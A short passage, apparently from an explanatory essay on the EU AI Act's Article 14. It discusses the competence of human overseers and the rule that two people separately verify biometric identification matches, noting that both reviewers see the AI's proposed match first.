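The duty to choose competent overseers fits the evidence better, if competence means skill at the specific task. A hospital that checked only job titles would have counted even the least experienced mammogram readers as qualified.

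Article 14 goes further for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles the review by a senior colleague and has the same weakness, because each person sees the AI's proposed match before forming a view.
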